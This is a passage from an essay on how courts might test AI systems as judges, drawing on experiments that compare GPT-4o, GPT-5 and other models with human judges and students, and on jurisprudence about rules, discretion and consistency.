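Posner and Saran used GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began. They ran each of the four versions 25 times, for a total of 100 rulings. They used the same 25 seeds for each version, one per run. A seed is a number that determines the random choices the software makes as it picks words. The trial judgment averaged about 164,000 words, too long for the model to process along with the other documents, so GPT-4o first summarised it and the precedent. It received the agreed facts, the briefs and the statute in full. They told it that it was an appeal judge and asked for a decision and a paragraph of reasons.

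Posner and Saran report the comparison as differences between groups. The affirmance rates in this table are calculated from those differences and their regression results. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Defendant | Precedent favours | GPT-4o | Judges | Students | GPT-4o minus judges | GPT-4o minus students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Affirming | 100% | 40% | 91% | +60 | +9 |
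| Sympathetic | Reversing | 80% | 83% | 60% | −3 | +20 |
| Unsympathetic | Affirming | 96% | 100% | 92% | −4 | +4 |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 72% | 88% | 61% | −16 | +11 |

Most of the disagreement between GPT-4o and the judges comes from the first row, where the law favours conviction and the defendant is likeable, and this is the only row with a statistically significant difference. The judges' 40% there is consistent with four judges out of ten, so the study's most striking result depends on the rulings of about ten people. Oddly, the second row shows that the judges affirmed Horvat's conviction more often when the precedent favoured letting him go. That 83% is consistent with five judges out of six, and Posner and Saran think the small sample may explain it.

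GPT-4o did not strictly follow precedent either. When the precedent favoured reversal, it still affirmed about three times in four, more often than the students did. Posner and Saran suspect that it had learned from its training data that appeal courts usually affirm. It might also have had a decent legal reason, since neither precedent was binding and the prosecution explained in its brief why *Vasiljević* should carry little weight. The experiment does show that the law affected GPT-4o's rulings. Switching the precedent lowered its affirmance rate by 22 percentage points, while switching the defendant changed it by only 6, which could easily be due to chance.

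The written reasons show a different contrast. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its rulings and policy in none. The judges mentioned precedent in 61% and policy in 16%, and the students mentioned policy in 63%. None of the three groups mentioned sympathy for the defendant, although it seems to have influenced the judges a good deal. Anyone who had only the judges' opinions would have taken them for formalists. Three judges also wrote reasons for affirming and then recorded a vote to reverse, a slip that GPT-4o never made. (Spamann and Klöhn corrected those three votes, and the table uses the corrected data.)

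Posner and Saran partly attribute the model's resemblance to the students to this silence. An LLM learns about judging largely from judgments and textbooks, in which judges apply the law and don't admit to liking one defendant better than another. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, Posner called this the "official story" of law. Students learn from the same kind of text and haven't yet spent years as judges. Posner and Saran also consider that developers may have trained the model to respect the rule of law, much as they train it to refuse dangerous requests. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

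### Telling it to judge like a judge

Posner and Saran then tried to prompt GPT-4o into ruling as the judges had. They first asked it to predict how 25 appeal judges would vote. It predicted 18 votes to affirm in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so its forecast barely changed with the precedent or the defendant.

Next they told GPT-4o that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is, and that it should too. It mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant. Its rulings came slightly closer to the judges' on average, but only because the precedent stopped affecting them.

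Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o Lon Fuller's 1949 article *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the judges would affirm Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when told to adopt each judge's philosophy and decide the appeal itself, it affirmed every time. Its reason for affirming as a legal realist was that the precedent was good policy.

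Telling the model that it was a subject in a social science experiment made no real difference. Only one prompt produced a sympathy effect, and it asked the model to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court had been right. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards behaving like the human judges. But by their own description, the effect was in the opposite direction, since GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic.

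A court that plans to adjust a system by instructing it should take these failures seriously. Telling GPT-4o to be a realist changed the reasons it gave but not the result, so an administrator who read only the opinions might think the instruction had worked.

### Fourteen replications

The study includes fourteen more runs of the whole experiment, on seven models, each at two settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. In twelve of these runs, the rulings were closer on average to the students' than to the judges'. The exceptions were both runs of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that, unlike most of the others, was not trained to reason step by step before answering.

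Both models were closer to the students than to the judges, but they behaved very differently. GPT-4o was on average 11 points away from the students and 21 from the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, was about 33 points from the students and nearly 60 from the judges. A model would produce distances roughly that large if it affirmed whenever the precedent favoured affirming and reversed whenever it favoured reversing. Gemini 3 Pro therefore seems to have followed precedent much more strictly than the students did, and it was further from the students than GPT-4o was from the judges.

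In four of the eight replications whose models could read the full documents, the defendant's character had an effect, once in the opposite direction to the judges'. Posner and Saran suggest that summarising had removed the subtle cues from GPT-4o's version of the case. But by their own account, the cues were only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. Whatever the reason for the difference, an examiner can't assume that LLMs in general are indifferent to the parties' characters.

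### A car accident near a state line

Critics said that an international war crimes appeal was far from a judge's ordinary work. The second experiment used a much more ordinary case, a car accident. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same materials to GPT-5.

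A passenger, Beatrice Parker, suffers severe injuries in an accident while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court has already valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, while Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The accident happens in one of these states, and both friends live in the other. Rodgers later moves to either Wyoming or South Dakota, and Parker sues him there.

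The experimenters varied three things, which gives eight versions:

- The court sits in Wyoming, where a *rule* says that the law of the place of the accident applies, or in South Dakota, where a *standard* selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case.
- The accident happens in Kansas and the friends live in Nebraska, or the other way round.
- Either Parker or Rodgers is the more sympathetic person. One version of a character might be a paramedic and another a drug dealer.

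Take the version in which the court sits in South Dakota, the accident happened in Kansas and Rodgers is the sympathetic one. The experimenters' correct answer comes out as follows:

1. A federal court in South Dakota has to use South Dakota's own method for choosing between state laws.
2. That method looks at where the injury and the careless driving happened, where the parties lived, and where their relationship was centred. The first two point to Kansas and the others to Nebraska.
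3. An official comment on the standard says that when both parties live in the same state, that state is likely to have the most significant relationship as far as damages are concerned. The South Dakota Supreme Court applied the law of the shared home state in two earlier cases.
4. What counts is where the parties lived at the time of the accident. Both lived in Nebraska then, so Rodgers's later move to South Dakota makes no difference.
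5. Nebraska law therefore applies, and Parker recovers $750,000.

A judge who sympathised with Rodgers would favour Kansas law, which would save him half a million dollars in damages, some of which he would otherwise have to pay himself. Nine of the twelve judges who had this version chose Nebraska law, and GPT-5 chose it in all 25 runs. In a Wyoming court, Kansas law would have applied to the same accident because the car crashed in Kansas.

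### 52% and 61%

GPT-5 gave the experimenters' answer in all 200 runs, 25 for each version. Gemini 3 Pro also gave it every time. The judges gave it in 32 of 61 cases (52%), about as often as a coin toss would. Neither the judges nor the models favoured the more sympathetic party.

Posner and Saran also report that judges followed the law 61% of the time. This second figure comes from a regression that scores a ruling as +1 if it followed the law and −1 if it didn't. If a share p of rulings followed the law, the average score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The regression puts the judges' average at 0.22, so

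p = (1 + 0.22) / 2 = 0.61

The two figures differ because the regression gives each of the eight versions equal weight, while the judges were spread unevenly, with 48 given a South Dakota version and only 13 a Wyoming one. Judges did better under the Wyoming rule (10 of 13 correct) than under the South Dakota standard (22 of 48), and equal weighting gives the Wyoming results more influence. It therefore raises the share correct from the 52% these judges achieved to 61%, an estimate of how an evenly divided group would have done. That estimate offers little reassurance, because it rests partly on two Wyoming versions in which every judge was right but which had only two and four judges.

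### Why the judges avoided the cap

The judges' departures from the law were partly systematic. If they had all followed the law as the experimenters understood it, 46% would have applied Kansas law, which caps damages, but only 31% did. *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reported the unexpected finding that judges preferred the law that fully compensated the plaintiff.

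Posner and Saran call this cap aversion and distinguish it from sympathy. A judge may think Parker's injuries entitle her to full compensation even if she sells drugs. In the file, the judge read about her injuries in gruesome detail and then learned that Kansas law would cut her award by two thirds. Many real judges dislike such caps. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck them down, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, after the experiment.

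If judges were avoiding the cap, we would expect them to do it more where the law gave them more room, and they did. The share of judges who applied the cap was 8 percentage points below what the law required in Wyoming and 17 points below in South Dakota. Two Wyoming judges avoided the cap by invoking a public policy exception, and both said in their opinions that the cap was the reason. But there were so few judges that these differences could be due to chance, and Posner and Saran don't claim to have established that judges were averse to the cap.

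Many of the rulings have a more ordinary explanation. In South Dakota, 26 judges gave the answer that the experimenters counted as wrong, and 14 of them wrote that the parties had different home states. They had considered where Rodgers lived when Parker sued him, but the legal test depends on where he lived at the time of the accident. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (summary published by Lutzi, 2023), Klerman and Spamann observed a possibly related pattern: judges who were supposed to apply the South Dakota standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident, as if they were in Wyoming. A judge who wrongly thinks that the parties' home states cancel each other out has little to rely on except the place of the accident.

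One judge in this experiment did eventually mention sympathy. The judge chose Kansas law where the experimenters expected Nebraska law, then remarked that the two awards were not enormously far apart, "a possible thought on the sympathy scale", and added "I know, I know". The judge presumably would not have included this remark in a published judgment.

### The models that did worse

Weaker models made some of the judges' mistakes. GPT-4o followed the law in 90% of its runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92%, OpenAI's o4-mini in 79% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. Most of GPT-4o's wrong rulings contained the same error about when to determine the parties' home states. A third of its wrong rulings cited Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason for applying Nebraska law, although none of the judges who made the same wrong choice in South Dakota mentioned the cap.

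Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both scored 50%, slightly below the judges. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the parties' shared home state, which was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. A South Dakota court that tested it on its own cases would therefore have seen a perfect score, while a Wyoming court that used it without testing would have got the wrong law in every case of this kind.

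That result matters more to a buyer than the average does. The 61 judges were wrong about half the time, but in different directions, so colleagues on an appeal court might have corrected some of their errors. Every copy of GPT-4.1 would have made the same error. An examiner therefore has to test the exact model the court will use and report the results separately for each legal rule.

### How far the comparison is fair

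Posner and Saran agree with critics that 200 runs of GPT-5 are not 200 judges. The runs are more like asking one person the same question 200 times. They show that GPT-5 answers this question very reliably, but they are little evidence of how it would answer a different one. A court would learn more from a test of 200 different legal problems, with a few runs of each, than from eight versions of a single accident, each run 25 times.

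The prompt may also affect a model's answers. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, found that models' answers to constitutional questions were highly sensitive to wording and to counterarguments. In the car accident case, however, GPT-5 still followed the law every time when Posner and Saran changed the instructions to tell it that it was part of an experiment.

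The human judges were short of time and had no clerks or colleagues to help them, while GPT-5 received the full text of every cited case at once. Spamann and colleagues defend the time limit in the war crimes experiment by pointing out that single judges decide many real cases in about an hour on a limited record, and that most of their participants finished early. Time pressure is also one reason courts are interested in AI. So the experiments may be a fair guide to how a model compares with a hurried judge, but not with one who has a week and a good clerk.

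In both files, the facts were also already settled, competent lawyers had written the arguments, and someone had selected the relevant sources. This is like a judge in the dispute over the builder's invoice already knowing what the builder and the homeowner had agreed on the doorstep. The experiments test whether a model can apply law it is given, but not whether it can find the right law by itself or notice that an unrepresented homeowner has left out her best argument.

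The most serious problem is that South Dakota law may allow more than one right answer. Klerman and Spamann argue that the state's courts have in effect turned the standard into a rule that the law of the shared home state applies. Posner and Saran doubt this. The standard lists several connections, and the sources in the file allow judges to depart from the law of the shared home state for various reasons, in some versions even because another state has the better law. One judge who chose Kansas law cited the car rental, the accident and months of medical treatment there, and called the argument from the parties' shared home "trivial". That is a recognisable legal argument, although the opinion misstates why Rodgers had been living in Nebraska.

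If either answer was acceptable in South Dakota, only the three Wyoming judges who chose the wrong state departed from the law, and the judges' score rises from 52% to 95%. The right score is probably somewhere in between, because 14 of the South Dakota judges reached their result through a plain mistake about the parties' homes. GPT-5 scores 100% either way, but the size of its lead depends on a question of South Dakota law on which the experimenters disagree with Posner and Saran.

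### Moving to real cases

Posner and Saran had another reason to start with invented cases. Most disputes end without a published judgment, so the published ones are an unusual sample. They are now working on real cases in a follow-up, *Artificial Appellate Courts*, which simulates panels of judges with LLMs. They also cite a study by other researchers in which language models predicted the outcomes of Brazilian federal appeals better than human experts did. As with any forecast, this doesn't show that the models would have decided the appeals correctly.

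A court could combine the advantages of real and invented cases by testing the system on the court's unpublished files. It might take fifty closed disputes about building work and ask several experienced judges, working separately, what the law requires in each. If the judges agree on a case, their answer can be used to score the system. The remaining cases belong in a separate test of discretion, because scoring the system against the majority view would repeat the South Dakota problem.

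The court could then alter the files as the experimenters did. It could make copies in which the builder sues a month before or a month after the six-year time limit expires, and others in which he is polite or swears at the homeowner. A fit system's ruling should change with the dates but not with the builder's manners. The court should also include some changes that seem legally relevant but shouldn't affect the ruling, such as adding a precedent from another country, because GPT-4o sometimes relied on a loosely relevant Hawaiian case when it chose the wrong state.

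### A better judge, or a worse one

Posner and Saran are not sure that a system that passed all of these tests would be a good judge. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of their war crimes study, they concluded that AI should support human judges rather than fully copy them. In the full study, they reject the possibility that GPT-4o was simply the better judge, because the model ruled like law students. If strict adherence to precedent made a better judge, they argue, students would be better judges than professionals are.

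The argument is weaker than it sounds. People have many reasons not to make students judges, such as that students have never run a trial or questioned a witness and know little law outside their courses. These reasons don't show that the students were wrong about specific direction. The comparison also fits recent models badly, since Gemini 3 Pro's results were so far from the students'.

Formalists answer the dilemma by saying that legislatures and higher courts make the law so that people can know where they stand, and that a judge who departs from it takes a decision that belongs to someone else. Posner and Saran describe a study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that seems to support this. New York law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. A statistical model with the same information predicted that risk better than the judges did, and Kleinberg and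 his colleagues estimated that using it could have cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges did worse partly because many also considered how serious the charge was, which the statute deliberately excluded. In this case, following the law more closely would have kept many people out of jail.

Realists reply that most statutes, unlike that one, don't reduce a decision to one measurable risk, and that legislators can't foresee every case. Judges who bend a rule to avoid an absurd or cruel result may help the law keep public support. Posner and Saran write that, on this view, a strictly formalist AI could endanger the rule of law. They also suggest that the New York judges' partial disobedience was a normal part of how a legal system works.

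The two experiments don't support the realists equally. A judge who refuses to cut Parker's award can state the reason openly, as the two Wyoming judges did. Rodgers could appeal and argue that the public policy exception doesn't cover damages caps. Many people would call the refusal just, though the legislators who enacted the cap presumably had a reason for it.

The war crimes rulings are much harder to defend. Horvat's later work for reconciliation might justify a shorter sentence, but the judges were deciding whether he was guilty. Posner and Saran note that remorse might suggest he lacked a guilty mind, but no judge wrote that. Horvat was also a Croat and Vuković a Serb, so the experiment can't rule out that some judges reacted to nationality. And since the judges didn't mention either man's character in their opinions, a losing party would have had nothing to appeal against. It is hard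 to see this as wisdom an AI judge should copy.

Posner and Saran argue that an AI judge that behaved like human judges would decide partly on grounds such as sympathy and then write opinions that cited only the law. They doubt that any democracy would accept this from a machine. A formalist might add that people accept it from human judges mainly because they don't know judges do this.

In the later car accident study, Posner and Saran left open whether LLMs are "becoming better than human judges or worse". A legislature doesn't have to settle the question for all of law at once. If it wants courts to soften a damages cap in terrible cases, it can write a hardship exception into the statute, where everyone can see the departure and argue about it. A system that follows the law would then have to apply the exception, which means judging which injuries are terrible enough.

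## Test how it uses discretion

A hardship exception to a damages cap has to be fairly vague because no legislature could list every terrible injury in advance. Legislators use general words to cover disputes they will never see, and sooner or later someone brings a case that the words fit badly.

Aristotle gave the classic account of this in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued that law has to be general, but on some matters no general statement is right in every case. He attributed this to the variety of human affairs and didn't blame the lawmaker. Equity, in his sense, means that a judge corrects the law by deciding as the lawmaker would have with this case in view. He compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

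Aristotle's account gives a machine a definite question: what would these legislators have said about this case? An LLM has been trained on many parliamentary debates and can at least attempt an answer. An examiner can check some of the answers, because legislatures sometimes amend a statute after an awkward case, though the model may have been trained on the amendment too.

### An ambulance in the park

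The best-known modern example comes from Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. A rule bans vehicles from a public park. It plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the plain cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this uncertainty at the edges of general words "open texture". Better drafting can't remove it, because lawmakers can't foresee every situation and haven't decided what they want in the ones they don't foresee.

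Lon Fuller replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that even the core depends on purpose. As Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller imagined patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary English, yet few people would think the rule was meant to keep it out.

Suppose a council bans vehicles from its park to keep it quiet and safe for pedestrians. A jogger collapses there, an ambulance drives across the grass to reach him, and a warden fines the driver £60. The driver appeals.

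*Text.* An ambulance is as much a vehicle as a car is. A judge who stops here upholds the fine.

The by-law's purpose of quiet and safety doesn't readily help the driver, because a siren is loud and a heavy van on a footpath is dangerous. The purpose favours the driver only if the judge states it more generally, reasoning that the council wanted quiet and safety because it cared about the people in the park, one of whom was dying. The by-law doesn't specify how generally to state its purpose.

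Another statute may exempt emergency vehicles, and many legal systems accept a defence of necessity for someone who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm. If neither applies, the judge must decide whether to read an unwritten exception into the by-law, and how wide to make it. It could cover ambulances, emergency vehicles answering a call, or anyone trying to save a life. All three would clear this driver, but only the third could clear a neighbour who drives the jogger to hospital in her own car.

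Almost everyone would cancel the ambulance driver's fine, so we learn little when an AI system cancels it too. Deciding how wide to make the exception is harder. A system could reach the right result for a bad reason. If it ruled that an ambulance isn't a vehicle, for example, the crew could also park by the pond for lunch.

### Hart's choice and Dworkin's Hercules

Hart thought that in the penumbra, existing law doesn't settle the case, so the judge has to choose. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes his description of courts striking a balance "between competing interests". The choice may be sensible or foolish, but either way the judge makes a little new law.

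If Hart is right, these cases have no single correct answer, so an examiner can't score a system's rulings for accuracy. Someone also has to be responsible for the choice. When a judge limits the exception to emergency vehicles, people know who made the decision and can argue with her about it. When a model does so, the result comes from its training, and the people who trained it didn't have the park rule in mind. Caputo compares their work with that of judges. Several answers may fit a model's training data, much as several rulings may fit the precedents, so developers train models to prefer some answers on the basis of values such as fairness. In effect, the developers have then made part of a choice that Hart left to the court. A court could take it back by writing its own policy for the system, but it would then face the legislators' difficulty of writing rules before seeing the cases.

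Ronald Dworkin argued that the law still binds judges when its rules don't settle a case, because it contains principles as well as rules. His favourite example was an 1889 New York case in which a young man had poisoned his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. The statute on wills seemed to entitle him to it, but the court refused, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong.

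To explain how principles lead to an answer, Dworkin imagined Hercules, a judge with superhuman learning and patience. Hercules looks for the principles that fit the community's past statutes and decisions and give them the best moral justification. Dworkin held that the ruling that follows from these principles is the right one, even if ordinary lawyers never agree on it.

Wide reading mainly helps Hercules judge which principles fit the record. More than one set may fit well enough, and he then has to decide which is morally better. Dworkin's theory doesn't rule out a machine that does this well, but it would be hard to know when we had one, because the people who would check its answers disagree about these same cases. Two models might each work out a complete and coherent theory of the law and still rule differently on the neighbour's car, and she would reasonably ask why the court had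 bought one model rather than the other.

### The dismissed co-pilot

In *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) made a related argument about precedent. He discussed HYPO, Kevin Ashley's program for trade secret disputes. Given a new case, HYPO found similar precedents, ranked them, and suggested how each side might use them or explain them away.

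Sunstein's own example is an airline that dismisses a co-pilot for refusing to fly a plane he believes is unsafe. In his imaginary state, employers may dismiss people for any reason, but the courts have made exceptions for workers who refuse to commit a crime or who help the police. They have refused to make one for workers who report a bank's possible violations to a credit bureau. His argument goes like this:

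1. The co-pilot's case resembles each precedent in some ways and differs from it in others, so counting similarities doesn't settle which is closest.
2. A similarity matters only in the light of some principle that explains the precedent.
3. At least two principles fit all the precedents. Perhaps an employer may never dismiss someone for a reasonable judgement that lives are at risk. Or perhaps an employer may always dismiss someone who disobeys a reasonable, job-related order that involves no crime.
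4. To choose between them, the court has to ask which is better. That is partly a factual question, about whether a co-pilot's veto would make flying safer or just ground more planes, and partly a moral one.
5. Therefore nobody can reason by analogy in law without making good evaluative judgements.

HYPO could not make such judgements, so Sunstein regarded it as an improved search engine. He answered "Not yet" to the question of whether computers could reason legally, but accepted that later programs might propose competing principles and give reasons for preferring one.

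An LLM can now write out either principle and defend it, as an advocate would. But Sunstein's argument is about judges, who have to prefer one principle because it is better. A model's preference might only reflect which view appears more often in its training data or which its developers happened to reward.

*Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* offers a rival account in which lawyers begin by perceiving a similarity, and their training and experience shape what they perceive. On this view, a model that has learned from thousands of cases seems better suited to judging. It might still misjudge similarity when a case is unlike any of them. In *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019) thought that drawing analogies in novel situations required comprehensive common sense, and concluded that it was infeasible for machines and likely to remain so.

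### Cheap justice and frozen law

Even a very capable system could change what people expect from a court. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman distinguish equitable justice, which relies on a judge's moral discretion in each case, from codified justice, which applies standard procedures to everyone. Codified justice existed before AI, for example in American sentencing guidelines. Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI to shift the balance toward codified justice, because it is cheap, seems impartial and gives companies something to sell.

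They also expect the law to adapt to AI. Some American definitions of murder require a "malignant heart", which calls for a moral judgement. If AI courts handled measurable facts quickly and well, this requirement would start to seem inefficient. Legislators might then remove it from the definition because it was slow to apply, even though nobody had argued that it was mistaken.

A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, compares this with video refereeing in football. Video generally decides whether the ball crossed the line. The human referee makes the final decision on a possible penalty, but the reviewer thinks the replay may lead the referee to follow the letter of the rule rather than a sense of what is fair.

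AI judges might also stop the law from changing. D'Amato was content to leave reform to legislatures, but judges have made some important reforms. In 1991 English judges held that a husband could be guilty of raping his wife, although legal writers had said the opposite for more than two centuries. An AI judge that had learned the law from those writers, and gave their view as much weight as earlier courts had, would have let the husband go.

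Re and Solow-Niederman explain that human courts keep changing because judges grow older, live through events that no lawmaker planned for, and eventually retire and are replaced by younger people with different views. An AI judge might stay exactly as it was. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, adds that a rule becomes harder to change once it is translated into software, and that the common law is already conservative enough. Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, argues that AI threatens modern law's aspiration to help people perceive moral matters better, a step that comes before reform.

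LLMs change the problem somewhat. They are trained on the work of critics and dissenting judges as well as orthodox textbooks, so they can argue for overruling a precedent if someone asks. Developers also replace them often, so the law might change suddenly when a new version comes out, without any court or legislature deciding that it should. And if courts publish judgments that models wrote, later models will learn from them, which could make an early choice about ambulances very hard to reverse.

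### Guide dogs and parrots

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, ran five experiments on how 13 current models behave when a rule's words and its purpose conflict. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A man with an unruly dog breaks the text of the rule and defeats its purpose. A blind man with a trained guide dog breaks only the text, while a man with an unruly monkey defeats only the purpose. Some colleagues having dinner do neither. The other stories were about vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each person had broken the rule.

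The stories were already online, so a model might have remembered how people respond to them. For the first experiment, Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote matching stories after the models' training had ended, with a squawking parrot in place of the monkey. They gave either the old or the new set to 115 people and to four models, and ran each model 240 times.

Text and purpose both affected every model's ratings in both the old and new stories. Breaking the text raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the old stories but only 2.78 in the new ones, a difference that the researchers had not planned and could not explain. The effect was also smaller in the new stories for all four models. The difference among people was small, so it is weak evidence by itself, but a model is unlikely to have memorised it.

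The second experiment used four newer and cheaper models, four versions of the instructions and a reversed rating scale. The models' average ratings still tracked the human averages closely. The median correlation was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the lowest was 0.78.

Two experiments then added a sentence telling the models to hurry or to reflect. People lean towards a rule's purpose when they have to answer within four seconds, and towards its text when they have to wait 15 seconds. The sentence didn't change how much time the models had, so it shouldn't have affected their answers. It had no effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3.2. But Gemini Pro classified text-only violations as breaking the rule 54% of the time when told to hurry and 70% when told to reflect, and the sentence affected all four of the newer, smaller models in some way.

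In the last experiment, Nunes and colleagues varied how much five recent models could reason before answering. Most gave similar answers at every setting, though Claude Sonnet 5 gave the text somewhat less weight when it reasoned more. The researchers also read a small sample of the models' written reasoning. It tended to rely on the text, even when someone had violated only the purpose, and rarely mentioned purpose. A party who read the reasoning would hardly have known that the ratings depended on purpose.

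Based on their results, Nunes and colleagues say that machines may now be able to identify features that are new but intuitively relevant, contrary to an old objection. They seem to be right about everyday cases. The models identified that a parrot can defeat the purpose of a rule about dogs, though nobody had explicitly programmed them with knowledge about pets. This also undermines Atkinson and Bench-Capon's prediction, at least as a claim about all novel situations.

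But the parrot is a fairly easy new case, because the experimenters had stated the purpose of each rule in the story and built the conflict around it. In the ambulance case, the judge had to decide how generally to state the purpose, and none of the five experiments required a model to do that. The participants were also members of the public, and they judged only whether someone had broken a rule, not whether the person deserved an exception.

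### How long is reasonable?

Standards leave more to the judge than rules such as a ban on dogs, and the most common standard in law is reasonableness. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions to 500 people and 26 models from six developers. They asked, for example, how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, or how many weeks a building project may overrun. About half of the people gave a figure they considered reasonable, and the others gave one they considered ideal. Each model gave a figure for what was reasonable 20 times per question and was told not to explain it.

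The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones, and on two questions, including the late building project, Patel and colleagues found no detectable difference. On 19 of the 25 questions, however, the models tended to answer higher or lower than people did. On 20, the spread of answers differed, usually because the models' answers varied much less. For example, nearly all the models gave the landlord 24 hours. Patel and colleagues say the models were treating a standard like a rule, which is close to what Re and Solow-Niederman feared.

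Some of the differences favoured governments and companies:

| Question | People (median) | Models (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

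The models' answer of 90 days in detention, where people said ten, is surely an exception to Patel and colleagues' claim that the models' typical answer was never wildly different from the human one. But the models may have known the law while members of the public were guessing. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a removal order, and California presumes that 24 hours' notice from a landlord is reasonable. If so, the models' answers are evidence of legal knowledge more than of bias, but they also show how easily a model can use a number from one statute to answer every question about what is reasonable.

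The study's format encouraged this. How much notice is reasonable depends on whether the landlord wants to fix a burst pipe or measure for curtains, and the questions left such circumstances out. They measured the models' starting points, but not whether the models would move away from them when the facts call for it, which is how a judge uses discretion.

Patel and colleagues also note that "reasonable" can refer to how long shops usually take to mop up a spill or how long they ought to take. A survey can answer the first question but gives only indirect evidence on the second. Similarly, a model can match people's judgements without justifying its choice. Suppose that 70% of the public would fine the neighbour who drove the jogger to hospital, and that a model predicts this exactly. She can still ask why the exception covers an ambulance but not her car, and "most people think so" doesn't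 justify the distinction. The experiments therefore don't refute Sunstein's argument, although his verdict on the programs of 2001 no longer applies to current ones. They also don't test whether the law would stop changing, because each model answered at a single point in time.

### What to vary

A court can build its test from the files on which its experienced judges disagreed. They need not agree on a result. They do have to mark which outcomes the law allows, so that the examiner can fail a system that goes outside the range, or that presents one permitted outcome as the only one. The examiner then changes the facts and compares the rulings. For the ambulance, the changes might look like this:

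| Change to the file | What a sound ruling does |
|---|---|
| The crew had driven in to buy coffee | Upholds the fine |
| A neighbour drove the jogger to hospital in her own car | Goes either way, but keeps to the exception stated in the ambulance case |
| A drone flew in with a defibrillator | Recognises that the council probably never considered this, and explains how far the ban should reach |
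| The council had voted down an exemption for ambulances a year earlier | Deals with the fact that the lawmakers foresaw the case |
| The by-law gives no purpose | Proposes one and defends how broadly it is stated |

For a standard such as reasonable notice, the examiner should vary the circumstances and see whether the answer moves away from 24 hours. The examiner should also swap the parties, so that a city is sometimes the landlord and sometimes the tenant, because the figures showed an advantage for governments. To test whether a system can cope with legal change, the examiner can supply a recent higher-court decision that departs from the older cases, and then an equally recent one that only appears to depart from them.

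All of this tests the system by itself. Karin Schwartz, a Californian judge, worries about what happens when a judge works with a system that would pass. In *The art of judging in the era of AI*, Schwartz (2026) imagines an AI analysis that identifies the right law, summarises the facts correctly, goes through the relevant factors and recommends a defensible result. The judge who reads it may not notice that other results were equally open to her, or she may know this and still find that the recommendation has become her starting point. Schwartz calls this "discretion flattening". In her example, the law lists several factors without saying how much each one counts. It leaves that weighing to the judge, but the AI system has already done it in its analysis.

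Schwartz considers the reply that a good brief or a clerk's memo has always had this effect. She answers that people tend to trust advice more when they think it comes from an algorithm, and cites experiments from 2019 in which they did. Those experiments aren't evidence about judges in particular, but a court could collect some. It could give one group of judges the file alone and another the file with an AI draft, and ask everyone to list the outcomes the law permits before ruling. Shorter lists in the second group would suggest flattening. The rulings would be harder to interpret, because judges who agree more after reading the same draft may have lost sight of their discretion, or may just have stopped disagreeing where the law was already clear.

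## Test whether its rulings are stable and hard to sway

Judges who all start from the same AI draft may at least treat similar parties alike. Consistency is one of the oldest arguments for machine judges, and D'Amato assumed in 1977 that they would be consistent. In *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, Peluso Lopes (2025) points out that the argument holds for software that works from fixed rules, but that an LLM can give different outputs for the same input. A court that wants an LLM for its consistency therefore has to measure that consistency and compare it with that of human judges.

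### How much human judges vary

Noise is unwanted variation between decisions in cases that should come out alike, and human courts have a lot of it. In San Francisco's immigration court, one judge granted asylum in 97.1% of cases over the six years to August 2025 and another in 4.8%, according to TRAC, an American research organisation that compiles government records. If a court assigns cases at random, its judges should get a similar mix of strong and weak claims, so most of a gap that wide must come from the judges. TRAC found a similar gap in New York in 2007, where one judge refused 91.6% of applicants and another refused 9.5%.

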